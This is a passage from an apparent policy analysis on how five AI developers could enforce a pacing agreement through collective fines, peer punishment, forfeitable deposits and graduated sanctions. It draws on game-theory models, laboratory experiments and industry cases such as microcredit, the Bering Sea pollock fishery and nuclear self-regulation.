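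|---|---|---|
| **Fine on the offender alone** | 8.20 | 11.35 |
| **Fine on the whole group** | 8.06 | 10.03 |

Collective fines made almost no difference when players couldn't punish each other. When they could, players contributed less under collective fines than under individual ones, and 36% of contributions fell below the required minimum, compared with 31% under individual fines. The theory predicts that collective fines will help most when players can punish each other.

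The fine was too small to make compliance worthwhile by itself. A player who contributed nothing instead of 11 tokens saved 5.5 and faced an expected fine of only 2.3, for a net gain of about 3.2. But another player could take away 4 tokens by spending 2, so a group that wanted to avoid the fines could have made free riding unprofitable at little expense.

Still, this is limited evidence about AI developers. The main reason to use a collective penalty is that members can identify offenders better than an outsider can, but in this experiment the computer, acting as the outsider, identified every offender perfectly. The players also could not track a particular offender from one round to the next, whereas A's rivals would remember what it had done. Only 19 groups played the versions with peer punishment. In a statistical model that allows for each player's repeated decisions, the overall effect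 of collective fines is too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a collective fine will produce effective policing, but it does not rule it out.

Other experiments give mixed results. Chapkovski describes one by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda in which one randomly chosen member lost their share of the common good if the group contributed too little. This resembles a collective penalty because every member shares the risk. Players thought the procedure unfair, but it substantially increased cooperation. However, the risk of exclusion rose with the number of players who contributed too little, so each player had a direct reason to contribute. In an experiment on corruption, the threat of penalising every official who had accepted a bribe did not prevent bribery.

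A penalty may work better if the members choose it. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, gave players unreliable information about each other's contributions but accurate information about the total. The players could commit in advance to punishing the whole group if the total fell below a target, and cooperation was higher with collective punishment. This is closer to the developers' position, since they would also know more about the group than about any one member. But the experimenters guaranteed that the punishment would be carried out. A closely related paper, *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, points to laws and contracts as the source of that guarantee outside the laboratory, and developers in different countries may have neither. An outsider could provide the guarantee if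 the developers agreed to the penalty beforehand and let the outsider collect it.

### Borrowers and fishing boats

Lenders have tested collective penalties with larger stakes. In microcredit, the business of making small loans to poor borrowers, many banks make each member of a group responsible for the others' debts. They expect members to exclude unreliable borrowers and press each other to repay. In *Group versus Individual Liability*, Giné and Karlan (2009) tested the effect of this shared liability in two randomised trials in the Philippines. In one, the bank removed group liability from existing groups. In the other, it randomly assigned villages to group or individual liability. All the groups kept meeting weekly.

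The published version of Giné and Karlan's study found that removing group liability did not increase defaults, and that after three years the existing groups that had switched to individual liability were larger. A summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that individual liability attracted more new clients and made existing centres 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. But without group liability, bank officers were less willing to open groups in new areas.

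These trials are stronger evidence than the laboratory games because borrowers had real loans at stake and the bank randomly assigned the collective penalty. They suggest that the penalty added little to borrowers' other reasons to repay. The weekly meetings may have been the main reason people repaid, since the embarrassment of missing a payment in front of neighbours may be enough without a threat to the others. Regular meetings at which evaluators report on every developer might similarly achieve much of what a collective fine is supposed to do, and be less likely to drive careful developers away. But a developer tempted by a decisive lead has far more to gain than a borrower who misses a payment.

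The pollock fishery in the Bering Sea, off Alaska, shows that an outside threat can lead members to create their own penalties. Pollock boats accidentally catch Chinook salmon, which they may not keep or sell. In *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management in the Bering Sea Pollock Fishery* (2010), the National Marine Fisheries Service combined a limit on this bycatch with agreements that give boats a reason to avoid salmon. The overall limit is 60,000 Chinook a year, and vessels that join an agreement can fish under a higher limit than those that don't.

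The fleet designed these agreements to stay below the limit and avoid a shutdown, according to the Global Seafood Alliance, an industry group. The Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Chinook Salmon Economic Data Report Program* explains that, under the agreements, the industry penalizes vessels that exceed a limit set by their own part of the fleet. Avoiding salmon can be expensive. One fisherman told the Alliance that his boat sometimes had to travel 200 or even 400 miles instead of 80, and could use 5,000 gallons of fuel on a trip.

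The regulator combined the collective limit with individual incentives. *The Evolution and Integration of Approaches to Mitigate Chinook Salmon Bycatch* explains that these incentives were meant to work even when the fleet was far below its limit. In such years, catching a few more salmon would bring no risk of a shutdown, so the limit gave each boat little reason to be careful. A penalty that applied only after a serious accident would likewise give AI developers little reason to police smaller breaches until an accident seemed close.

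It is harder to say how many salmon the arrangement saved, because a low bycatch may mean either that boats avoided salmon or that there were few to catch. The arrangement has lasted, though, and in 2016 the regulator extended it to chum salmon, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management in Alaska*.

The fishery also has two advantages that AI developers lack. Fishermen and managers both use the bycatch data, so the industry can tell which vessels are responsible. And the regulator has legal authority over the whole fleet, which makes it a central enforcer. The case therefore shows what an industry may build under a credible threat, but not who could make such a threat to developers in several countries.

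### How members may turn against the rule

A collective penalty can give members a reason to hide a breach instead of stopping it. Suppose C discovers that A has started a forbidden run. If C tells the regulator, all five pay the fine, so C loses 12. If C stays silent, it faces a 30% chance of the fine, an expected loss of 3.6, plus 3 units of direct harm from the breach, for a total of 6.6. So C would stay silent, even if reporting A would end the breach at once. The regulator could solve this by exempting a developer that reports a breach, though it would then need to check for false accusations.

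The developers may also conceal breaches together. Suppose the regulator adds a safeguard that costs each developer 2 units a quarter and protects only the public. If all five comply, each loses 2.6 units, including the cost of false alarms. If they all ignore the safeguard, each pays an expected 3.6 in fines, so compliance is better. But if they cover for each other and reduce the chance of an alarm to 5%, each loses only 0.6 plus the cost of concealment. They therefore do better by concealing breaches if concealment costs each of them less than 2 units. Heckathorn studied this kind of rule, which members can break without harming each other, and his prediction of revolt is more plausible here.

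Outside pressure may also weaken cooperation that already exists. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2022) show that interventions can have unexpected consequences in groups that govern themselves through social norms, as fishermen often do. AI developers that voluntarily tell each other about accidents might stop if that information could lead to a fine for all of them.

Rewards can cause a different problem. Kitts (2006), in *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, ran computer simulations of groups whose members were rewarded for contributing to a common good. Under many conditions, members encouraged each other to contribute. But when they had to compete for the rewards, they could develop norms against contributing, because one member's effort reduced the rewards others could expect. A later mathematical analysis, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action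 Norms*, finds that the usual benefits of a close-knit group may reverse under such competition.

A fine on all five developers does not create this rivalry, since they all pay the same amount. A government contract reserved for the most cautious developer would, because each would have to exceed its rivals' safeguards to win. They might then all prefer an understanding that nobody does more than the minimum. A reward that any developer can earn by meeting a fixed standard would avoid this problem.

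Peer pressure can support a bad norm as well as a good one. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the usual public-goods game so that contributions harmed both the contributor and the group. Players still contributed more when they could punish each other, which made the group poorer. A designer who gives developers more power over each other also has to consider how they will use it.

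### Penalising the innocent

In the example, almost all the fines would fall on developers that had done nothing wrong. On the earlier assumptions, only 24% of alarms are true, and even when an alarm is true, four of the five developers are innocent. The breacher therefore pays about 5% of the total. With embedded evaluators, its share rises only to about 8%.

Chapkovski sets out two common replies to the objection that this is unfair. One is that the other members were negligent because they could have prevented the breach but did nothing. This is reasonable if they knew about the breach or could easily have found out, but secrecy makes that unlikely for rival AI developers. And if the alarm was false, there was no breach to prevent.

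The other reply is that the benefits of preventing breaches outweigh the harm to the innocent. That depends on whether the penalty works, and neither Chapkovski's experiment nor the microcredit trials found that it improved compliance. The argument is stronger for companies than for individuals, because a fine is less severe than imprisonment, and Nakao and Chai point out that shareholders already bear the cost of their corporation's wrongs. It is stronger still if the developers accepted the rule in advance. But a developer that joined only because a regulator threatened something worse did not consent as freely as one that could have refused.

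Unfairness can also weaken compliance. Most of Chapkovski's participants rated collective fines as unfair, and contributions were higher among players who thought their regime was fairer. Developers might also have a financial reason to comply less under a collective fine. Once C believes that A is in breach, C can gain 6 units from its own breach without making a fine any more likely. An individual fine would still give C a reason to comply.

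To protect careful developers, the agreement can exempt from the collective fine any developer whose evaluators confirm that it has complied. A developer that expects everyone to comply would then accept inspections costing up to 0.6 units a quarter, and one that expects a rival to breach would accept inspections costing up to 3.6. But an exempt developer no longer pays for its rivals' breaches, so it has less reason to police them. The fine would then work mainly by persuading developers to accept inspection.

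## Penalties that developers impose on one another

If evaluators can tell which developer broke the agreement, the other developers can penalise it without harming innocent companies. They need to control something that the offender wants to keep, and someone has to accept the losses that come from taking it away.

### What developers could withhold or take

| Penalty | Cost to the developers that impose it | Effect on a leader |
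|---|---|---|
| Stop sharing safety research and threat information | An accident or theft at the excluded company becomes more likely and may harm them too | Small if the leader's own research is ahead |
| End access to models or cloud computing | Lost revenue, and perhaps a lawsuit | Large only if the leader relies on a rival's computing power |
| Exclude the offender from joint purchasing | Smaller orders, and so higher prices for those who remain | Small, because the leader can place large orders alone |
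| Withdraw good standing | Little money, but a risk of retaliation | Depends on whether customers, insurers and governments care |
| Take a deposit | Every member has to lock up money in advance | As large as for anyone else |

Exclusion does the most harm to a developer that depends on its rivals. This is usually a laggard, but the leader is more likely to win the race with a secret run. Withholding threat information, such as a warning that hackers are trying to steal models, may also backfire. In the example, a third of the harm that A's breach does to each rival comes from the risk of a shared accident, and A would become more dangerous if it knew less about safety. Competition law also limits how far rivals may jointly refuse to deal with a competitor.

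Developers can easily withdraw a rival's good standing, but by itself this is only a public statement. It could hurt even a leading developer if a government or large customer bought only from developers in good standing. The developers would then judge who qualified, and the buyer would enforce their judgement.

A deposit works on both leaders and laggards, as long as an outsider holds the money. Suppose again that a breach has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 300, and that the others always notice it by the end of the quarter. Even with permanent reversion, A gains about 31 units on average by breaching. To deter A, the deposit would need to be worth about 31 units today if A lost it after any breach, or about 45 if A lost it only when it failed to win.

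### Why each developer waits for another to punish

A breach can go unpunished even when everyone knows about it, because each rival may wait for another to punish it. This is called second-order free riding. Suppose developer A commits a breach, and any one of its four rivals can stop it by giving up 2 units. Rival B gains a net 1 unit if it acts itself, but 3 if rival C acts instead.

If the four decide at the same time without coordinating, there is an equilibrium in which each waits with the same probability, x. B must then do equally well by acting, which brings a certain 1 unit, and by waiting, which brings 3 units if at least one of the others acts:

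1 = 3(1 − x³).

This makes x about 0.87. The chance that all four rivals wait is x⁴, or 58%, so most breaches go unpunished even though everyone knows about them and punishing is worthwhile for any single rival. With only two rivals, both would wait 44% of the time, so adding potential punishers makes punishment less likely.

The agreement could name the developer that has to impose each penalty, perhaps in rotation. But somebody would then have to penalise a developer that skipped its turn, and each developer would again prefer to leave that to someone else.

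People in laboratory experiments punish more often than self-interest predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Every token a member put into a joint project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Members could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. They punished free riders heavily even when they could gain nothing from it, and the punishment increased the further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. This punishment sharply increased cooperation. Anger at free riders seems to explain much of the punishment, but a company's board may be less willing to spend shareholders' money to punish a rival out of anger.

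Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared agreements, penalties and a combination of the two. Players divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource, such as a fishery, that yielded less when the group overused it. In the versions with penalties, players saw what each person had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports how much the groups with 25 tokens per player earned:

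| What players could do | Share of maximum earnings, before fees and fines | Share of decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Punish only | 39% | – |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | – |
| Design their own agreement and fines | 93% | 4% |
| Decline the chance to design them | 56% | 42% |

When players could punish but not talk, the fees and fines cancelled out the whole improvement. Groups that held a single discussion beforehand ended up with 69% of the maximum, even after these costs. Ostrom also notes that players did not abandon cooperation for good after a breach, although the simplest repeated-game calculation assumes they would.

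The last two rows are weaker evidence than the rest. Only six groups could design their own rules, and four did. Those four may have contained more cooperative people, who would have done well under any rules. Still, the results suggest that developers should agree on what counts as a breach and what the penalty is before anyone has the power to punish. It is less clear that developers could copy the groups' success, because the players could see exactly what everyone had done.

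### Paying for punishment in advance

A pooled sanction makes second-order free riding easier to see. If every developer must pay into an enforcement fund at the start of the quarter, everyone knows who has paid, even if nobody breaches. With peer sanctions, nobody can tell which developers would never punish until a breach occurs.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models the difference between peer and pool punishment. In the main simulations, five players at a time may join a project. Each can contribute 1 unit, which triples in value and goes to the other participants. If all five contribute, each earns 2 units, while a player who stays out earns 1. A peer punisher pays 0.7 units to fine a free rider 0.7. A pool punisher pays 0.7 before the project begins, whether or not anyone will need punishing. Players tend to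 copy whoever earns more.

For a population of 100 in which players always copy higher earners and rarely experiment, the formulas in the paper give these long-run shares:

| Punishment available | Nobody penalises those who refuse to punish | Punishers also penalise those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Peer only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Pool only | 14% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |
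| Both | 95% peer punishers | 100% pool punishers |

Under peer punishment, penalising those who refuse to punish makes little difference, because nobody can identify them while everyone contributes. Those who refuse may then spread by chance until free riders can return. A punishment pool can penalise them immediately, which makes cooperation very stable. But each player earns only 1.3 units under the pool instead of 2, because the pool costs money even when there is nobody to punish.

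This is a reason for the developers to treat an unpaid subscription as a breach. Inspectors could detect it without seeing inside anyone's data centre, and a false alarm would be unlikely.

It is less certain that developers would adopt such a system on their own. In the model by Sigmund and colleagues, both kinds of punishment emerge only if players can opt out of the project and, by doing so, earn more than they would if everyone took part and nobody contributed. An AI developer that stays out of a pacing agreement is still in the race and still exposed to the risk of an accident at a rival. The model also leaves out the punishment of cooperators and doesn't specify who supervises the pool.

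### Keeping the enforcer honest

The body that runs the pool needs its own reason to punish violations. Otherwise it might overlook one to avoid a quarrel with the largest subscriber, or in return for a bribe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, study a group in which one member stops producing and specialises in punishment. This enforcer loses something each time it punishes, but it benefits from the others' cooperation. It punishes offenders because, if it failed to, everyone would permanently stop cooperating and it would lose those benefits.

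When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish an offender once, as hard as it is willing to, and for everyone to resume cooperating immediately. If the group also withdrew cooperation, it would hurt the offender more, but it would reduce what the enforcer gains by punishing.

In the five-developer example, suppose the members together pay an enforcement body 1 unit a quarter more than it costs to run. At a discount factor of 0.9, the body's future surplus is worth 9 units. If failing to penalise A would end the agreement, the body will therefore accept a cost of up to 9 units to do so. Suppose instead that every breach also brings eight quarters of racing, during which nobody pays the body. Its future surplus is then worth only 3.9 units, so that is the highest cost it will accept.

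The same reasoning shows roughly how large a surplus the body needs to stay honest. If A is about to lose a deposit of 26.7 units, it could offer the body almost that much to overlook the violation. The body would lose more than it gained by taking the bribe if its surplus is about 3 units a quarter, or 0.6 from each developer. This assumes that the other developers always notice a corrupt decision. If they notice only half the time, the surplus has to be twice as large.

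Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a group gains from an enforcer if its members are patient, the group is large or punishment is effective. If punishment is less effective, the group has to combine it with some withdrawal of cooperation. They also point out that a specialised enforcer makes accidental collapse less likely. When members respond to any breach by withdrawing cooperation, a single mistake can start a breakdown. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a member appears to breach and the enforcer then makes a mistake too. If false alarms occurred in 5% of quarters and the enforcer mishandled one in 20 of them, both errors would occur together in only 0.25% of quarters.

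### Those who commit but do not punish

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, apply peer and institutional punishment to an AI race. They extend the two-developer race from *To regulate or not*, in which unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both do. The developers follow one of five strategies:

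- commit, develop safely and punish a partner that cheats
- commit and develop safely, but never punish
- commit and then cheat
- refuse to commit and develop unsafely
- refuse to commit but develop safely anyway

Developers that keep their commitments still develop unsafely if the other side refuses to commit. Punishing a developer that breaks its commitment slows that developer down, but it also slows the punisher.

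Developers that commit but never punish, known as second-order free riders, do not dominate at any level of risk in the main results. When the risk of a setback is low, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate. At intermediate risk, those that commit and punish dominate. At high risk, developers act safely without any commitment.

The speeds help explain why punishers do well. In one version, punishing reduces the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher overtakes the cheat. A committed developer that doesn't punish continues at 1 while the cheat continues at 1.5, and loses. If neither partner cheats, punishers and non-punishers earn the same. In another version, punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive.

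This result may not carry over to five developers. With only two developers in each race, the punisher cannot leave the punishment to a third or fall behind one. If B slowed to a speed of 0.7 to punish A, then C, D and E would overtake it at a speed of 1, and B would lose the race despite beating A.

Han and colleagues also model an outside institution slowing down developers that cheat. The results are similar, though worse at intermediate risk when the institution's penalty is smaller. Committed developers no longer have to punish anyone, but they also don't have to fund the institution, so the model doesn't test whether they would.

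The freedom to refuse prevents over-regulation because nobody punishes a developer that never made a promise. When the risk is low, two openly unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so refusing makes sense. At a setback risk of 60%, a developer that refuses faces an unsafe rival and earns 31 per round, whereas mutual commitment would bring 51. A pacing agreement could copy this by binding its members only while enough rivals also belong. But these payoffs leave out harm to the public, which may be a good reason to penalise a developer that has promised nothing. Han and colleagues also suggest enforcing the commitments with legal contracts, which may be difficult when the developers are in different countries.

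### Where a forfeited deposit should go

With a deposit, no developer has to slow down and fall behind to punish another. If each company has its own monitor, with the same 5% and 30% alarm rates as before, the deposit has to be about 26.7 units, the same as the transfer calculated earlier.

If the other four share A's deposit, the group loses nothing, but each rival receives 6.7 units when the monitor accuses A. If B could plant evidence that raised the chance of a false alarm against A from 5% to 30%, B's average payout would rise by 1.7 units, and B would gain if the fabrication cost less than that. A would then be equally likely to lose its deposit whether it complied or not, so the deposit would no longer deter A from breaking the rules.

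Paying the money to an outside fund removes this motive. Rivals might still want to weaken A as a competitor, but they would no longer be paid for it. But false alarms now cost each member about 1.3 units a quarter (0.05 × 26.7). This leaves the agreement worth 88 to each developer, the same as under a common penalty of that size. With embedded evaluators and 60% detection, the deposit falls to 12.1 units and the agreement is worth 94.5.

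The developers could recover the loss if the fund paid each of them a fixed 1.33 units a quarter, whatever the monitors reported, so that no developer's payment depended on a verdict against a rival. If everyone complied, these payments would equal the fund's average income from false alarms.

| Who receives the deposit | Value of the agreement to each developer | Who gains from an accusation |
|---|---|---|
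| The other four developers | 100 | Each of the four, by 6.7 units |
| An outside fund that keeps it | 88 | The fund |
| An outside fund that pays fixed rebates | 100 | The fund |

The fund would need reserves for years with few alarms. It should have no influence over the monitors, since it profits from every accusation. For the same reason, the evaluators should not be paid from forfeited deposits.

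After losing its deposit, A has to replace it to remain a member. If the fund keeps the deposits, staying is worth 48 units more to A than a permanent race, so A would pay the 26.7 units. But this holds only if A's departure would send everyone back to racing. If the other four continued to restrain themselves, A could leave and earn 16 units every quarter.

Locking up the money is a smaller burden. If the deposit earned no interest and the developers could otherwise earn 2% a quarter, locking it up would cost each of them about half a unit a quarter.

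### Retaliation, spite and mistaken punishment

A developer penalized by a rival may retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation. Players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

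Players may retaliate even if they don't know who punished them. Ostrom describes a few acts of "blind revenge", in which people who had been fined punished those who had taken least from the shared resource, suspecting that they had imposed the fines. If a pooled body imposed the penalties, A would have no single rival to blame. But if the fund were small and A knew that B had pushed for the case, A could still end a partnership with B.

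Some players punish cooperators without provocation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public-goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished generous contributors so often that the opportunity to punish did not increase cooperation. This was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. AI developers might punish a company that exceeds the agreed safeguards because it can make them look careless. The agreement should therefore allow penalties only for breaches that it defines in advance.

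Mistakes are a more serious problem for the five developers. Suppose that one of them is in breach in one quarter out of 20, and that all five are equally likely to be the offender, so each company is in breach in one quarter out of 100. For each company, a true alarm occurs in 0.3% of quarters and a false one in 4.95%, so only about 6% of the alarms that name a suspect are correct. Even if all five always complied, there would be one wrongful forfeit a year on average.

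Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, tested how people punish when the evidence can be wrong. Groups played for 50 rounds, and in the noisy version the record showed 10% of contributions as failures to contribute. With accurate records, stronger punishment led to higher earnings. With noisy records, being able to punish at ordinary strength left groups worse off than having no punishment, even in the long run. Being able to punish more severely increased cooperation only enough to offset the costs of punishment, so groups earned about as much as they would have without it.

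A pooled body can reduce mistakes by investigating before it takes a deposit. If an investigation clears 80% of innocent suspects and confirms 80% of guilty ones, a complying developer would lose its deposit in 1% of quarters and a breaching one in 24%. The deposit would have to rise from 26.7 to 29 units, but wrongful forfeits would cost each member an average of 0.29 units a quarter instead of 1.33. A compliant group would suffer one wrongful forfeit every five years on average. Rivals acting alone would struggle to investigate as well, because the suspect would have to reveal its secrets to them.

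### Two industries that policed themselves

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it works. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant and grade its performance. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting, where those with the worst plants face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

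The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure, which was most effective there after a regulator had closed the plant. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but conditions did not improve enough. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed it after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner bluntly that its management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

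The chemical industry tried self-regulation without comparable penalties. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of safe and environmentally responsible management, but at first no outside auditor checked their compliance and the programme had no explicit sanctions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. Members may have differed from the other companies in ways the comparison missed, but *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which tried to correct for such differences, found that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

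Responsible Care may have improved companies' reputations whether or not they changed their conduct, which would have attracted companies with something to hide. The association later required outside certification. The White House Accord already includes outside audits, but like the early Responsible Care program, it has no legal force.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better model for inspections than for enforcement. When it began, most American nuclear companies had regional monopolies, so they could lend engineers to one another without losing customers. They also shared a regulator that could close any plant in the country. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no single regulator can stop all of them from training a model. They could copy INPO's private grades and meetings of chief executives, but would need forfeitable deposits or some other penalty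 to replace the threat of closure.

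## How severe, how long and how forgiving

A deposit must be large enough to deter a breach, but small enough that a wrongly accused developer would rather replace it than leave the agreement. Without embedded evaluators, a deposit of 26.7 units is just enough to deter a breach. But if an outside fund keeps forfeited deposits, false alarms cost each developer 12 units over the life of the agreement.

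Suppose a cautious designer doubles the deposit to 53.3 units. The developers were already complying, so the larger deposit prevents no additional violations, but false alarms now cost each developer 24 units. The agreement is worth 76 units to each developer, only 36 more than a permanent race, so a developer that had just lost its deposit would not pay 53.3 units to stay in. In general, a deposit of L costs each developer 0.45L in false alarms, so a developer will replace it only if L ≤ 60 − 0.45L, or L ≤ 41.4 approximately. A designer who is unsure of the detection rate should set the deposit somewhat above 26.7, but a deposit above 41.4 would drive out innocent developers.

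This upper limit assumes that if one developer left, the others would go back to racing. They might prefer not to.

### Punishments the parties would rather cancel

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin doubt any threat that would hurt the punishers as well as the offender. After a breach, the parties can talk, and they will probably overlook it if that leaves them all better off. Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that is worse for every party than another situation it could lead to. Permanent reversion fails this test, but racing forever without any agreement passes it, so a plan can be stable by this test and still be bad. Economists have proposed several rival definitions, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the problem as a longstanding challenge.

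A punishment can pass the test if the wronged party gains by carrying it out. In Farrell and Maskin's example, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player that cheats on a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with −1. The penalty is for the offender to cooperate for a round while the victim does not:

| Round | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| The offender cheats | 3 | −1 |
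| The offender accepts the penalty | −1 | 3 |
| Both cooperate again | 2 | 2 |

Cheating gains the offender 1 but loses it 3 in the next round, so the penalty deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 1/3. The offender could refuse the penalty and earn 0 instead of −1, but it would face the same penalty in the next round, so it accepts the penalty under the same condition. The victim earns 3 instead of 2 during the penalty, so it has no reason to cancel it. Permanent reversion would also need a discount factor of at least 1/3, so making the penalty renegotiation-proof does not raise the required discount factor here.

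In other games, renegotiation-proofness restricts what the parties can agree. When two firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that a deal maximising their joint profit is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets nearly a third of it. A firm that gets less has so little to lose that its rival cannot punish it without giving up profit too. A pacing agreement that leaves a laggard with almost nothing may have the same weakness. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's 1989 proofs and repairs it with slightly more demanding conditions. The two-firm example can be checked directly and still holds.

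The five developers cannot copy that example directly. If B to E raced for a quarter while A kept to the limits, A would earn −2, but each of the others would earn 7 instead of 10, so all five would want to cancel the penalty. Sharing A's deposit among its rivals works better, because each would lose its 6.7-unit share by waiving the penalty. But sharing also rewards false accusations. If an outside fund keeps the deposit instead, the rivals gain nothing by enforcing the penalty, and A could pay them to drop it. In that case, the agreement should leave the decision to the enforcement body and not let members waive penalties.

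A more serious problem arises if A walks out and races. The other four may tolerate this to keep earning 7 each instead of 4. They could also compromise by letting only some of them resume. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies players who recover a deposit at the end if they have cooperated throughout. It finds that such milder punishments need a larger final reward, because the offender still benefits from those who cooperate. In the example, if two rivals resume and two hold back, A earns 10, the same as it earned by complying.

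Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own definition suits more than two players, because a smaller group may strike a separate deal. But the four would have to enforce that deal among themselves. Each could still gain 6 units by secretly breaching, while the deal gives it only 3 units a quarter more than a race would. With 30% detection and 5% false alarms, a breacher would lose only 4.7 units on average even if the threatened punishment were a permanent race, so the deal would collapse. With embedded evaluators, the expected loss rises to 10.2 units and the deal holds. Better monitoring therefore makes it easier for the four to carry on without A, and harder for them to convince A that its departure would restart the race. They would need another way to deter A from leaving, such as a deposit that A forfeits if it does.

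### Making the offender owe more

Climate negotiators have a similar problem, because countries that respond to one country's excess emissions by abandoning their own cuts harm themselves. *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) proposes instead that a country that falls short has to cut more in the next period, while the others may cut less, so the total stays at the agreed level.

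The five developers could apply this to joint safety research. Suppose each owes 10 units of work a quarter. A unit of work costs the developer that does it 1 unit of earnings and is worth 0.4 to each of the five, including itself. In a simple version of the rule, each developer's next duty is 10 plus the difference between its own shortfall and the average shortfall. If A does only 5 units of work, the average shortfall is 1, and the duties change as follows:

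| | Work owed | Work done | Work owed next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| **B, C, D and E, each** | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | 50 | 45 | 50 |

A saves 5 units of cost and loses 2 units of benefit, a gain of 3. The next quarter A bears the cost of 4 extra units of work, equivalent to 3.6 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so the shortfall leaves A worse off. Each of the others saves 1 unit of cost and would lose that saving by forgiving A. The 5 missing units are never made up, but the total recovers immediately.

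If A refuses to do any work, its duty grows from 10 units to 18, then 24.4, and continues towards 50. The others' duties shrink towards zero, so cooperation fades gradually and A has a reason to return at every stage. The rule also wastes little when the evidence is wrong. With a 30% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the adjustment has to be 3.3 times as large, so if A were accused of the same shortfall, it would owe 23.3 units and the others 6.7 each. A false accusation would be unfair to A, but the group would still do 50 units of work.

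The developers could also owe weeks of delay before using a new model in research. The comparison with emissions is weaker here, because a country that emits too much this year can largely make up for it by emitting less later, but a developer cannot give back a capability it has gained. Even if it deletes the model, its staff remember what worked. If a forbidden run gives A a lead worth 1 more unit in every later quarter, A's gain rises from 3 to 12, and the adjustment has to be 3.3 times as large even if everyone always sees the breach.

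The effect of a delay also depends on which developer waits. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, whereas the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most advanced developer. If laggard E breaches and the rule shortens leader A's delay in return, the total delay is unchanged but the danger may increase. Safety research is also harder to measure than emissions, because a developer could fill its quota with useless work. Compensating duties therefore suit missed contributions to a common effort, but a forbidden training run needs a different remedy.

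### Starting small and escalating

Graduated sanctions start small and increase if the offence is serious or repeated. Ostrom found them in many long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. A light first penalty lets a user who made a mistake stay on good terms with the group, and reminds everyone that somebody is checking.

This evidence comes from comparing cases, so it cannot show that graduated sanctions made the systems last. Communities with few serious breaches may not have needed harsh penalties. The users could usually see what their neighbours were doing, and no single theft of water could permanently end the competition.

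Graduated sanctions help the developers because the heavier penalties follow repeated alarms, which are stronger evidence of a breach than a single alarm. If each company has its own monitor, a complying developer has a 1.4% chance of two or more alarms in a year, while one in breach all year has a 35% chance. A breach therefore makes two or more alarms in a year 25 times as likely, compared with 6 times for a single alarm in a quarter. But if only one company in 100 is in breach, 80% of the companies with two or more alarms are innocent.

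A light first penalty would not deter a major breach. With a deposit of 5 units, a developer that breaches for one quarter would gain 6 units and expect to lose only about 1.1. Graduated sanctions are therefore better for late reports, incomplete records and missed inspections. For a large undeclared training run, the first penalty has to be severe enough to deter by itself.

### Leniency when actions are misread

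In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people respond when a hostile act may be a mistake. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. A player could give up 2 points so that the other gained 3 to 8, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and the other player saw only the resulting move.

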